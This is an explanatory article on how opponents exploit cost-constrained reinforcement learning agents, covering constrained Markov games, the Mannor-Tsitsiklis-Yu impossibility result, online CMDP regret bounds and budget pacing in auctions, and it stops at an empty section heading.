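# How opponents exploit cost-constrained agents in competitive reinforcement learning

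## What is a cost-constrained agent, and what counts as exploiting it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Reward alone often doesn't capture everything the agent should do. For example, a delivery robot should be quick without hitting people, and a bidding program should win auctions without exceeding its budget. Researchers in constrained (or "safe") reinforcement learning therefore give the agent a second signal, the cost, and a limit on how much cost it may incur. An agent that must earn reward under such a limit is a cost-constrained agent.

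Much of the theory concerns a single agent with no opponent. In a competition such as a race, an auction or a robot ball game, the other side's moves also affect how much cost the agent incurs. An opponent's easiest way to beat the agent may then be to force it to choose between exceeding its cost limit and giving up the win.

### One agent and one limit

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, which brings a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, which makes later steps count for a little less, a policy has an expected total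 reward and an expected total cost:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent's problem is to earn as much as possible without exceeding the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

Most algorithms do not attack this directly. They turn the limit into a price. Take a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and charge the agent $\lambda$ for every unit of cost above $d$:

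$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].$$

This is the same problem, as taking the minimum for a fixed policy shows. If the policy's cost exceeds $d$, raising $\lambda$ lowers the bracket without bound, so the policy scores minus infinity. If its cost is within $d$, the minimum is reached at $\lambda=0$, where only the reward remains. Maximising over policies therefore picks the highest-reward policy within the limit.

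Papers differ on the order of the maximum and minimum in this formula. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the maximum on the outside, as above, while *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the minimum on the outside. In a CMDP, both orders give the same answer if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, a property called strong duality. The second order is much easier to work with because, for any fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda c$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common approach of training on this adjusted reward with any standard method while adjusting $\lambda$ in parallel.

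At the optimum, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the agent's best reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. A multiplier of zero means that the limit doesn't reduce the agent's reward, while a large one means that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to stay within it.

### Average and hard constraints

The limit in a CMDP applies to expected cost, the average over many runs. Suppose that a collision costs 1 and a scrape costs 0.01. A car that collides on one trip in a hundred and a car that scrapes something on every trip both have an expected cost of 0.01 per trip, so they satisfy the same limits.

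A hard constraint forbids any violation at any step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical formula, $h(x_t)\le 0$ for all $t\ge 0$, where $h$ is zero or negative exactly on the safe states. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a limit on expected cost does not provide this guarantee, and an agent may break even the average limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

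Other constraints fall in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common versions. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run. Another requires the total cost of every run to stay within a budget with probability 1. Satisfying one constraint can guarantee another. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so an average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per run also caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at 1 in 100. If cost can never be negative, an average limit of zero means that the total cost of a run is zero with probability 1.

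The choice between an average limit and a hard constraint matters more in a competitive game than for a lone agent. An average limit above zero gives the agent an allowance, and the opponent can influence where and how fast the agent uses it up. A hard constraint gives no allowance, so the agent cannot win from any state where winning requires a violation.

### Adding an opponent

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the one-agent model "solipsistic" because other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games instead, which Shapley (1953) had introduced in *Stochastic Games*. In a two-player Markov game, the agent picks an action $a$ and the opponent picks an action $b$ at the same time, and the next state depends on both. The opponent's policy is $\nu$, and $J_r(\pi,\nu)$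 is the agent's expected reward when it plays policy $\pi$ against $\nu$. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is $-J_r(\pi,\nu)$.

A best response to a policy is the policy that does best against it. An agent that knew $\nu$ would play a best response to $\nu$. Since it usually does not know, the standard yardstick is what it can guarantee. Under standard conditions a zero-sum Markov game has a value $V^*$, which satisfies

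$$V^*=\max_\pi\min_\nu J_r(\pi,\nu)=\min_\nu\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\nu).$$

The agent has a policy that earns at least $V^*$ against every opponent, and the opponent has one that keeps every agent from earning more than $V^*$. Either policy may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can beat any predictable player.

Exploitability measures how far a particular policy falls short of that guarantee. In the definition used by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, a paper on competing robots, it is

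$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=V^*-\min_\nu J_r(\pi,\nu),$$

the value of the game minus what $\pi$ earns against the opponent that does worst by it. A policy with zero exploitability may still lose to a strong opponent, if the game itself favours the other side. It just never gets less than the game allows it to secure.

Outside toy games nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so researchers freeze the agent's policy and train an attacker against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) did this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, using Laser Tag, a simple grid game with no cost limits. They trained agents for 25 million steps against copies of themselves. Attackers then learned to beat them in fewer than 15 million steps on average, although some of the agents were hard to beat. A trained attacker may not be the best possible one, so the damage it does is only a lower bound on what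 the best attacker could do, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Whose behaviour decides the cost?

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game in which at least one player has a cost limit. The agent's expected cost is now $J_c(\pi,\nu)$, with two arguments, and the opponent's policy enters it by two routes. To see them, fix the opponent's policy and average over its actions. The agent then faces a one-player problem with

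$$c_\nu(s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,c(s,a,b),\qquad P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The opponent can change both what an action costs (a rival who bids higher makes winning more expensive) and which states the agent visits. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (Altman, Sarkar and Solan, 2007) uses the averaging step in a game where only the constrained player controls the state transitions. Against a fixed opponent, that player's best-response problem is a CMDP, but the CMDP is different for each opponent.

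This is why "the agent satisfies its constraint" is incomplete without a set of opponents $N$. The full claim is that $J_c(\pi,\nu)\le d$ for every $\nu$ in $N$. If $N$ contains only the opponents from training, the claim covers only them. Wu and colleagues make the same point about robots, noting that a policy that stays within its cost budget against training opponents may exceed it against an unfamiliar one.

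Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) argue in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that treating opponents as noise, and leaving a margin for it, misses how opponents behave. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block, while a hesitant one may prompt drivers to speed up and close the gap. Because the other drivers' behaviour depends on the car's own policy, a range of disturbances fixed in advance may leave out the ones that this policy provokes.

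The rules about fault matter too. Wu and colleagues study two four-legged robots that race to opposite ends of a small field. If they collide, the robot that was moving faster toward the other is at fault and immediately loses, so a robot that stands still in the right place shifts the risk of fault to an opponent that keeps moving.

### The doorway game

As an example, take a small game with two states, *open* and *contested*. Each round starts in the open state, where the agent chooses between a side route and a fast route. Without seeing the agent's choice, the opponent either blocks the fast route or stays away.

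The side route gives the agent a reward of 0.4 at no cost, whatever the opponent does. The fast route gives a reward of 1 at no cost if the opponent stays away. If the opponent blocks, play moves to the contested state, where the agent either pushes through (reward 1, cost 1) or yields (reward 0, cost 0). The round then ends. The opponent tries to keep the agent's reward low and has no cost limit. All figures are undiscounted averages per round.

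Three simple policies cover most of what can happen:

| Agent's policy | Opponent stays away | Opponent always blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Side route | reward 0.4, cost 0 | reward 0.4, cost 0 |
| Fast route, push if blocked | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Fast route, yield if blocked | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

With no cost limit, the agent takes the fast route and pushes whenever it meets a block. It earns 1 against every opponent, including those that block, and no policy can earn more, so the value is 1.

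If the limit is instead zero, and the agent must respect it against every opponent, the agent can't push. Any chance of taking the fast route and then pushing has a positive expected cost against an opponent that always blocks. If the agent takes the fast route with probability $p$ and yields when blocked, the same opponent leaves it with $0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0$. The agent therefore takes the side route, which guarantees 0.4, and an opponent that always blocks can hold it to exactly that. The value has fallen from 1 to 0.4 without the opponent having to block the agent, because the agent never takes the fast route.

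### Two ways to lose

An opponent can exploit a cost-constrained agent by making it break its limit, or by making it lose reward in order to keep the limit. The bottom two rows of the table show each kind of exploitation on its own. The agent that always pushes looks safe, with a cost of 0, until an opponent blocks and the cost rises to 1. The agent that always yields never breaks its limit, but an opponent that blocks takes away its entire reward.

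The lost reward has two parts. The limit of zero itself causes the drop from 1 to 0.4, which better training cannot recover. The further drop from 0.4 to 0 comes from the yielding policy, since the side route was available. Only this second part is exploitability as defined above, so exploitability is $0.4-0=0.4$ for the yielding agent and zero for the agent on the side route.

The formula alone gives a meaningless result for an agent that breaks its limit. The pushing agent earns 1 against everyone, so its "exploitability" under a limit of zero comes out as $0.4-1=-0.6$, which is better than perfect. An evaluation should therefore either report the worst-case cost alongside the worst-case reward or combine the two, as Wu and colleagues do by counting a violation as an immediate loss. Combining them gives a single score, but requires deciding in advance how bad a violation is compared with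 an ordinary defeat.

### Three kinds of opponent

The opponent in the doorway game aims only to lower the agent's reward and has no cost limit of its own, so the constraint is one-sided. Raising the agent's cost is not a goal in itself. The opponent will force a conflict between cost and reward if that lowers the agent's reward, but not otherwise.

If the rival also has a limit, tactics that put pressure on the agent may use up the rival's own allowance. In *Optimal CO2 storage management considering safety constraints in multi-stakeholder multi-site CCS projects* (2025), for example, several operators store carbon dioxide underground, and each has a cost signal for excessive reservoir pressure, which could fracture the rock that seals the gas in. Sometimes the players share one limit. In the zero-sum game in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent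 Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the two players' combined consumption of a resource must stay below a cap, so whatever one player uses is unavailable to the other.

Another kind of adversary, such as a saboteur or a tester looking for failures, wants the agent to violate its limit, whether or not this helps the adversary win. Altman and colleagues call this attitude aggressive, and they contrast it with the indifferent attitude of a player who ignores whether the other side meets its constraints. In *Constrained Games*, Altman and Solan (2009) show that the definition of the game must include these attitudes, because the equilibria depend on how much each player values the others' compliance, as well as on every player's payoffs and limits.

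A reward-minimising opponent and a cost-maximising one can behave quite differently towards the same agent. Against the agent that yields, the reward-minimiser blocks every time, while the cost-maximiser has no reason to block because the cost is zero either way. Against the agent that pushes, the reward-minimiser gains nothing from blocking, but the cost-maximiser blocks every time. Ganguly and colleagues note that, in general, the opponent that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for the constraint. An evaluator who tests the pushing agent only against rivals trained to win may therefore never see a block, and would record an average cost of zero even though any saboteur could raise it to 1.

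## How much can an agent earn if its average cost must stay within a limit against any opponent?

With a limit of zero, the agent in the doorway game can guarantee itself at most 0.4 per round. If the limit on average cost is above zero, the agent may push through some of the blocks. It isn't obvious how much more it can then earn, because the opponent decides when pushing has a cost. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, studied this problem for a game with a single state that the players repeat forever. The opponent in such a game can't do lasting damage by moving the agent into a worse position, because only the running averages of reward and cost carry over from one round to the next.

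### The repeated game and its value

In each round the agent picks a row $a$ and the opponent picks a column $b$ at the same time. One table gives the reward $R(a,b)$ and another gives the cost $C(a,b)$. Mannor and colleagues allow several costs and random noise, but a single cost without noise is enough to follow the argument. After $t$ rounds the agent has an average reward $\hat r_t$ and an average cost $\hat c_t$. In the long run its average cost must not exceed the limit $d$:

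$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\hat c_t\le d\quad\text{with probability 1, whatever the opponent does.}$$

This is stricter than the limit on expected cost in a CMDP, because it applies to the run that actually takes place. But it only limits the average, so the agent may exceed the limit for a while, as long as the effect on the average shrinks to zero over time.

Suppose the agent chooses rows with probabilities $p$ and the opponent chooses columns with probabilities $q$. Let $R(p,q)$ and $C(p,q)$ be the expected reward and cost of a round. Mannor and colleagues assume that for every $q$ there is some $p$ with $C(p,q)\le d$, so an agent who knew $q$ could always comply. Without this assumption, the opponent could pick a $q$ to which no compliant reply exists and play it in every round. Even the lowest-cost reply would then have an expected cost above $d$, so the average cost would stay above the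 limit forever.

An agent that can stay within its limit against each of the opponent's actions separately may be unable to do so when the opponent mixes them. Suppose the agent picks a row to guess which of two columns the opponent will choose, and a wrong guess costs 1. Against either column alone, the right row costs nothing. But if the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, every mixture of rows costs 0.5 per round on average, so an agent with a limit of 0.3 cannot comply. The doorway game doesn't have this problem because the side route never costs anything.

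When the assumption holds, the value of the constrained game is

$$v=\inf_{q}\;\sup_{p\,:\,C(p,q)\le d} R(p,q).$$

(The infimum and supremum are the minimum and maximum, except that the game may approach the value without reaching it.) So $v$ is what the agent's best compliant reply earns against the $q$ that makes those earnings lowest. Mannor and colleagues prove that the agent has a strategy that stays within its limit and earns at least $v$ on average in the long run. For any target above $v$, the opponent has a strategy that makes the agent either miss the target or exceed its limit.

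In the doorway game, the worst the opponent can do is block every time. The agent can push in a fraction $d$ of the rounds and must take the side route in the others, which earns $d+0.4(1-d)=0.4+0.6d$. A limit of 0.1 therefore raises the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.46. The guarantee rises by 0.6 per unit of the limit because pushing through a block earns 0.6 more than taking the side route. This rate is also the Lagrange multiplier.

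### Steering an average into a target

The formula for $v$ seems to favour the agent, since it lets the agent choose $p$ after seeing $q$, while in the game both sides move at once. The proof that the agent can earn $v$ anyway rests on approachability, a theory that David Blackwell published in 1956. It treats the pair $(\hat r_t,\hat c_t)$ as a point in the plane, which the agent tries to steer into a target region. Here the region contains every point with enough reward and an acceptable cost:

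$$S_\alpha=\{(r,c): r\ge\alpha,\; c\le d\}.$$

If the current average lies outside the region, the agent finds the nearest point of the region and draws a line through it, perpendicular to the segment joining that point to the average. The region is on one side of this line and the average is on the other. The agent needs a mixture whose expected payoff falls on the region's side, whatever column the opponent picks. Playing that mixture pulls the average towards the region. If the agent redraws the line and plays such a mixture every round, the distance to the region shrinks to zero.

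Such a mixture exists if the agent has a good reply to each separate $q$. For a given line, all that matters is how far a payoff lies to one side of it, so the round becomes a zero-sum game with a single payoff, and it makes no difference who commits first. Blackwell's theorem follows: the agent can steer its average payoff into a closed region that is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) exactly when, for every $q$, some $p$ gives an expected payoff in the region. If this fails for some $q$, the opponent can keep the average a fixed distance away. For $S_\alpha$, the condition is that the agent has a compliant reply worth at least $\alpha$ to every $q$, which is true exactly when $\alpha \le v$.

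The agent's mixture changes as the game goes on, and it has to. In an unconstrained zero-sum game the infimum and supremum can trade places, but Mannor and colleagues point out that here they generally cannot, because the set of permitted mixtures $p$ depends on $q$. A small example with a limit of 0.5 shows the difference:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 1 |
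| Bottom | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 0 |

If the order were reversed, the agent would have to commit to one mixture that stays within the cost limit against every opponent. Only an even mixture of Top and Bottom does so, and it earns just 0.5 against an opponent that always plays Right. An agent that adapts can do better. If the opponent plays Right at least half the time, the agent can always play Bottom, which complies with the limit and earns 1. If the opponent plays Right less often, the even mixture complies and earns more than 0.75, because it loses reward only when the agent plays Top and the opponent plays Right. The value is therefore 0.75. An agent whose policy is trained once and then frozen is in the same weaker position as one that commits to a single mixture, unless its policy takes into account how the opponent has played so far.

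### What hindsight would have earned

The value is what the agent can secure against the worst opponent. Other opponents may leave more on the table, and a good agent should pick it up. The natural yardstick is the reward-in-hindsight,

$$r^*(q)=\max_{p\,:\,C(p,q)\le d}R(p,q),$$

the most that a fixed mixture could have earned within the limit if the agent had known in advance how often the opponent would play each column. The lowest point of $r^*$ is the value $v$.

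For games without cost limits, James Hannan showed in 1957 that an agent can match hindsight in the long run against any opponent. Researchers call the shortfall regret, and Hannan's strategies make the average regret vanish. Mannor and colleagues show by a two-by-two example that a cost limit can make this impossible. The limit in their example is 0, and the row and column names below are only labels for its numbers:

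| | Opponent relents | Opponent presses |
|---|---|---|
| Bold row | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious row | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

A negative cost in one round offsets a positive cost in another. The agent always earns more by playing the bold row than the cautious one, but the bold row adds to its total cost whenever the opponent presses.

Suppose that the opponent presses with frequency $q$ and the agent plays the bold row with frequency $\alpha$. The average reward and cost are

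$$R=\alpha-(1-\alpha)q,\qquad C=2\alpha q-1.$$

Both rise with $\alpha$, so the agent should be as bold as the limit allows. If the opponent presses at most half the time, $\alpha=1$ keeps the cost at or below zero. If it presses more often, the highest permitted value is $\alpha=1/(2q)$. Substituting this into the reward gives

$$r^*(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0\le q\le \tfrac12,\\[4pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2q}-q & \text{if } \tfrac12\le q\le 1.\end{cases}$$

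The reward-in-hindsight is 1 when the opponent presses at most half the time, then falls to about 0.42 when it presses three quarters of the time and to 0 when it always presses.

### Pressing and relenting

To keep the agent below $r^*$, the opponent presses until the agent's overall share of bold rounds falls to three quarters or less. It then relents for as many rounds as it has just pressed, and repeats the cycle.

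The agent cannot outlast the opponent. If it stays bold more than three quarters of the time, the opponent never stops pressing, and the average cost settles at 0.5 or above. To stay within the cost limit, the agent must give way at some point in every cycle.

Now look at the end of a cycle, after $n$ rounds in total. The opponent has pressed in exactly half of all rounds, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1. When the last spell of pressing ended, at round $m$, the agent had been bold in at most $\tfrac34 m$ rounds. Even if it was bold in every round since, its total is at most

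$$\tfrac34 m+(n-m)=n-\tfrac14 m\le\tfrac78 n,$$

because the relenting spell was no longer than everything before it, which makes $m$ at least $n/2$. Only bold rounds earn a positive reward, so the average reward is at most 7/8. This happens at the end of every cycle, so the gap between the agent and hindsight never closes.

Suppose that in one cycle the agent plays boldly for 75 rounds while the opponent presses, then cautiously for 25 more. The opponent then relents for 100 rounds, and the agent plays boldly throughout. Its total reward is $75-25+100=150$ and its total cost is $75-25-100=-50$, so it averages 0.75 per round and leaves part of its allowance unused. Against the same opponent moves, playing boldly in all 200 rounds would have earned 1 per round at an average cost of exactly 0. But the agent could not have known that it was safe to stay bold. If it had stayed bold, this opponent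 would have kept pressing, and the rounds needed to cancel the excess cost would never have come.

### The highest attainable reward

Mannor and colleagues also show that the agent can get the convex hull of $r^*$ instead of $r^*$ itself. The hull, written $r^c$ here, is the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds $r^*$. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.) In the example, $r^*$ is 1 at $q=0$ and 0 at $q=1$, so a convex function below it cannot rise above the line $1-q$ between these two points. That line never exceeds $r^*$, since $1/(2q)$ is never less than $1/2$. Therefore $r^c(q)=1-q$. The gap is widest when the opponent presses half the time, where hindsight gives 1 and the hull gives 0.5.

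One strategy that attains the hull uses calibrated forecasts. Before each round, the agent predicts how likely the opponent is to press. The forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, the opponent presses in 30 per cent of the rounds for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and likewise for every other figure. Known methods produce such forecasts against any opponent if the agent can randomise its forecasts. The agent then plays the best compliant reply to each forecast, as if it were true.

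This works because, across the rounds with forecast $q_i$, the opponent pressed with frequency $q_i$, so the agent's cost averaged at most $d$ and its reward averaged $r^*(q_i)$. The agent's overall cost is an average of these group costs, so it stays within the limit. Its overall reward is an average of the values $r^*(q_i)$, so it is at least the value of the hull at the opponent's average frequency of pressing. The reward can still be less than $r^*$ at that frequency, as it is when the opponent alternates between long spells of pressing and relenting. The agent forecasts the pressing correctly but earns 0 while it lasts and 1 while the opponent relents, for an average of 0.5.

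With one cost limit, no agent can guarantee any continuous function that rises above the hull. The opponent's strategy in this proof is stronger than the one that gave 7/8. It splits the game into long phases with different mixtures $q_i$ and orders them by Lagrange multiplier, which is how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit, starting with the highest. The agent would gain by exceeding its limit in the first phase and making up for it later, but the opponent could prolong the phase, so the average must be within the limit by the time the phase ends. Saving allowance for later doesn't help either, because it would earn less reward then. The agent therefore does best by using exactly its limit in each phase, which earns the average of the $r^*(q_i)$.

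In the example, an extra unit of cost is worth 1 when the opponent presses and nothing when it relents, so the opponent presses first. It repeats the pattern on an ever larger scale, so any allowance left over from earlier rounds becomes negligible. If the two phases are equally long, the agent has earned about 0.5 per round at the end of each repetition. Mannor and colleagues prove this only for a single cost limit, because the proof sorts the phases by a single multiplier. They leave open whether the hull is still the best attainable function with two or more limits.

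The gap between hindsight and the hull does not make a careful agent more exploitable. The hull never drops below $v$, so an agent that attains it has no exploitability. In the example, an opponent that only wants to minimise reward would press all the time and hold the agent to 0, which is the most the agent could have earned even in hindsight. The gap matters when the opponent has reasons not to press all the time, perhaps because each press carries a penalty. Such an opponent can reduce the agent's reward more by choosing when to press than by pressing the same number of times at random.

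The doorway game shows this on a smaller scale. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the opponent blocks in one round out of ten. If the blocks come at random, the agent can push through all of them and earn 1 within its limit. But the opponent can instead block 60 per cent of the time in the first sixth of the rounds and stay away for the rest. During the blocking phase, the agent can push in only a sixth of those rounds and earns 0.5 on average. Its overall average is then $\tfrac16\times0.5+\tfrac56\times1\approx0.917$, which is the value of the hull at this blocking frequency. Blocking every round for a tenth of the game would be less effective, leaving the agent with 0.946.

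The hull is hard to attain in practice. Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient method for calibrated forecasting, and they note that the general theory guarantees convergence only at a rate of about $t^{-1/3}$, against $t^{-1/2}$ at best. So they tested two methods that need less computation on a computer's power management, where a controller decides when to put the processor to sleep. The reward is the power saved, and an interrupt that arrives while the processor sleeps incurs a cost of 1, because the user notices the delay. One method scores each action by its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, doubling $\lambda$ when the average cost is over the limit and halving it otherwise. The other method forecasts the next interrupt from recent ones and plays the best reply that meets the cost limit, or the lowest-cost action if the average is already too high. On a 90-minute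 recording with more than 500,000 interrupts, the forecasting method saved more power at the same average cost. However, the recording simulates an ordinary Windows user, who is a much milder opponent than one who times the interrupts to do harm.

### When only one side controls the cost

The impossibility arises only when both players influence the cost. If the cost depends only on the agent's row, the set of compliant mixtures is the same for every $q$. The reward of each compliant mixture is linear in $q$, and $r^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. It therefore equals its own hull, and the agent can attain it. If the cost depends only on the opponent, the assumption that the agent can comply means that every mixture complies, so the same argument applies.

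An opponent that attacks only the reward is therefore much less harmful, even in learning problems with many states. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study the case where an adversary chooses the losses (negative rewards) but the costs come from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm starts from a policy known to be safely within the limit and keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. Its total regret over $T$ episodes still grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret approaches zero.

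### Learning when an adversary sets the costs

The agent in the repeated game knows the two tables, but a learning agent usually doesn't. In research on online learning in CMDPs, the agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each without knowing the transition probabilities. The costs may differ between episodes, and they are either drawn from a fixed distribution (stochastic) or set arbitrarily (adversarial). The transition probabilities stay fixed in both cases, so the adversary can change what an action costs but not where it leads, whereas a real opponent can change both.

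Besides regret, these papers track the violation, which is the total excess over the cost limit across all $T$ episodes. The aim is for both to grow no faster than about $\sqrt T$. After a million episodes, the average regret and violation per episode would then be about one thousandth, times constants that depend on the problem. But a CMDP with one state and one step per episode is a repeated game, so the two-by-two example rules out this aim for adversarial costs when the benchmark is a policy that only has to meet the limit on average over the whole run.

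The usual response is to keep the small violation and settle for part of the reward. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, present an algorithm that handles both kinds of cost without being told which kind it faces, and that sees rewards and costs only for the actions it takes. With stochastic costs it achieves regret and violation of order $\sqrt T$. With adversarial costs the violation is still of order $\sqrt T$, but the reward is only guaranteed to be of the order of

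$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+H}$$

times what the best policy in hindsight would have earned. The number $\rho$ measures slack. It is the largest margin by which some single policy stays below the limit in every episode, however the adversary sets the costs.

*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) explains such fractions with a mixture of two policies. The agent plays the hindsight optimum with probability $\alpha$ and the safest policy otherwise. If each step can exceed the limit by at most 1, the optimum can exceed it by at most $H$ in an episode, while the safest policy stays below it by at least $\rho$. The mixture's expected excess is then at most $\alpha H-(1-\alpha)\rho$, which is zero when $\alpha=\rho/(\rho+H)$. With this $\alpha$, the mixture meets the limit in expectation in every episode, without needing later episodes to offset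 an excess, and a learning algorithm can compete with it. If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least the fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum's reward.

Because $\rho$ cannot exceed $H$, the fraction is never more than a half, and it can be tiny. If episodes have 100 steps and the safest policy stays below the limit by 1 in total, it is 1/101. The theorem also requires

$$\rho\ge T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112\,m},$$

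where $m$ is the number of cost limits. With one limit and the largest possible slack, $\rho=H$, this holds only from $T=112^4$, or about 157 million episodes. With a tenth of that slack it takes $10^8$ times as many. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so the algorithm may do well much sooner, but this theorem doesn't promise that it will.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues also show that a less demanding benchmark restores the stronger guarantee. If the benchmark policy must itself meet the limit in every episode, and the slack condition holds, both regret and violation are of order $\sqrt T$ even with adversarial costs. A policy that complies in every episode never adds to the violation, while one that complies only on average can add a lot if the agent plays it in the wrong episodes. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*,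 had earlier avoided the impossibility in a similar way, by changing the benchmark.

The doorway game with a limit of 0.1 illustrates how much these guarantees differ. Each round counts as a one-step episode in which the agent picks one of the three plans in the earlier table. The side route keeps the cost 0.1 below the limit, so $\rho=0.1$ and the fraction is $0.1/1.1\approx0.09$. The table leaves out constants and terms that vanish as the number of rounds grows.

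| Benchmark or guarantee | Opponent blocks 1 round in 10 | Opponent always blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-in-hindsight | 1 | 0.46 |
| Convex hull | 0.917 | 0.46 |
| Best policy that complies in every round | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of hindsight | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The fraction in the last row is lower than the 0.4 that the agent could get by always taking the side route. The bound covers every problem with the same slack, including those in which the safest policy earns nothing, so it doesn't account for what that policy earns in this game. The convex hull is specific to this game, but the agent needs to know the game's tables to attain it. For an agent that must learn the costs as it plays, the third row is the more informative guarantee.

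Later work has weakened the conditions but hasn't removed the fraction. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) keeps the violation at order $\sqrt T$ under adversarial costs even when Slater's condition fails, meaning that no policy has any slack. Its algorithm keeps estimating the costs and chooses among the policies that appear to comply, without using Lagrange multipliers. As its violations grow, it gives more weight to recent costs.

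Its reward guarantee is the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the *unconstrained* optimum, which is at least as high as the constrained one. In return, $\rho$ is defined more strictly, with the margin required at every state and action that the safe policy uses, not just over the whole episode. Without this margin, $\rho$ and the guaranteed reward are both zero, but the limit on violations still holds.

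Knowing the current round's rewards and costs doesn't remove the difficulty either. In the setting of Chiefari and colleagues, the agent sees the reward and cost of every available action before it chooses, and is uncertain only about future rounds. When an adversary chooses the rounds, the agent still secures no more than $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimum, because it doesn't know whether lower-cost rounds will follow, as in the pressing and relenting example.

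Chiefari and colleagues also show that, with several limits, an algorithm that weights each cost by a multiplier and adds them up may breach one limit because it stays far below another. Suppose there are two limits, each with a multiplier of 20, and the safe action stays 0.1 below both. Even with the highest possible reward of 1, its score is at most $1+2+2=5$. An action that also earns 1, but exceeds the first limit by 0.3 and stays 1 below the second, scores $1-6+20=15$, so the algorithm chooses it. Chiefari and colleagues prove that with suitable updates of the multipliers this cannot go on indefinitely, and total violation stays of order $\sqrt T$.

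### Bidding on a budget

An advertiser that bids in thousands of online auctions with a fixed budget is a cost-constrained agent whose rivals help set the cost. Rivals cannot force the advertiser over its budget, because staying out of an auction is free, but they can affect when the money is worth spending. If the advertiser spends early on modest bargains, it may have nothing left when prices drop, but if it saves, it may pass up those bargains for a price drop that never happens.

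Budget pacing is a common method. The bidder sets a target for spending per auction and scales its bids up or down as results come in (Stanford GSB, *Where the Bidding Never Stops*). *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that multiplies all bids by a single factor and adjusts it until spending matches the budget. The factor acts like a Lagrange multiplier, giving money more weight when the budget is running down too fast.

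In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro and Gur (2019) analyse a family of such strategies. Pacing is asymptotically optimal if rivals' bids come independently from a fixed distribution. Against arbitrary bids, it still achieves the best guarantee possible for any strategy, but that guarantee is much weaker. According to Chiefari and colleagues, Balseiro and Gur show that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the earnings possible with hindsight than the budget per auction divided by the highest value of an ad placement. With a budget of 10 cents per auction and placements worth up to $1, rivals' bids can hold the advertiser to a tenth of what it could have earned with hindsight.

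Rivals in a real market mostly have budgets and aims of their own, and the prices their bidding produces may be far from this worst case. Balseiro and Gur find conditions under which, when every bidder in a large market uses adaptive pacing, none can gain much by switching to another strategy, even one with complete information. Gaitonde and colleagues show that if all bidders use a natural form of pacing, the auctions create at least half of the best possible value, with each bidder's share counted only up to what it can afford.

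## How does an opponent steer play into states where winning and safety conflict?

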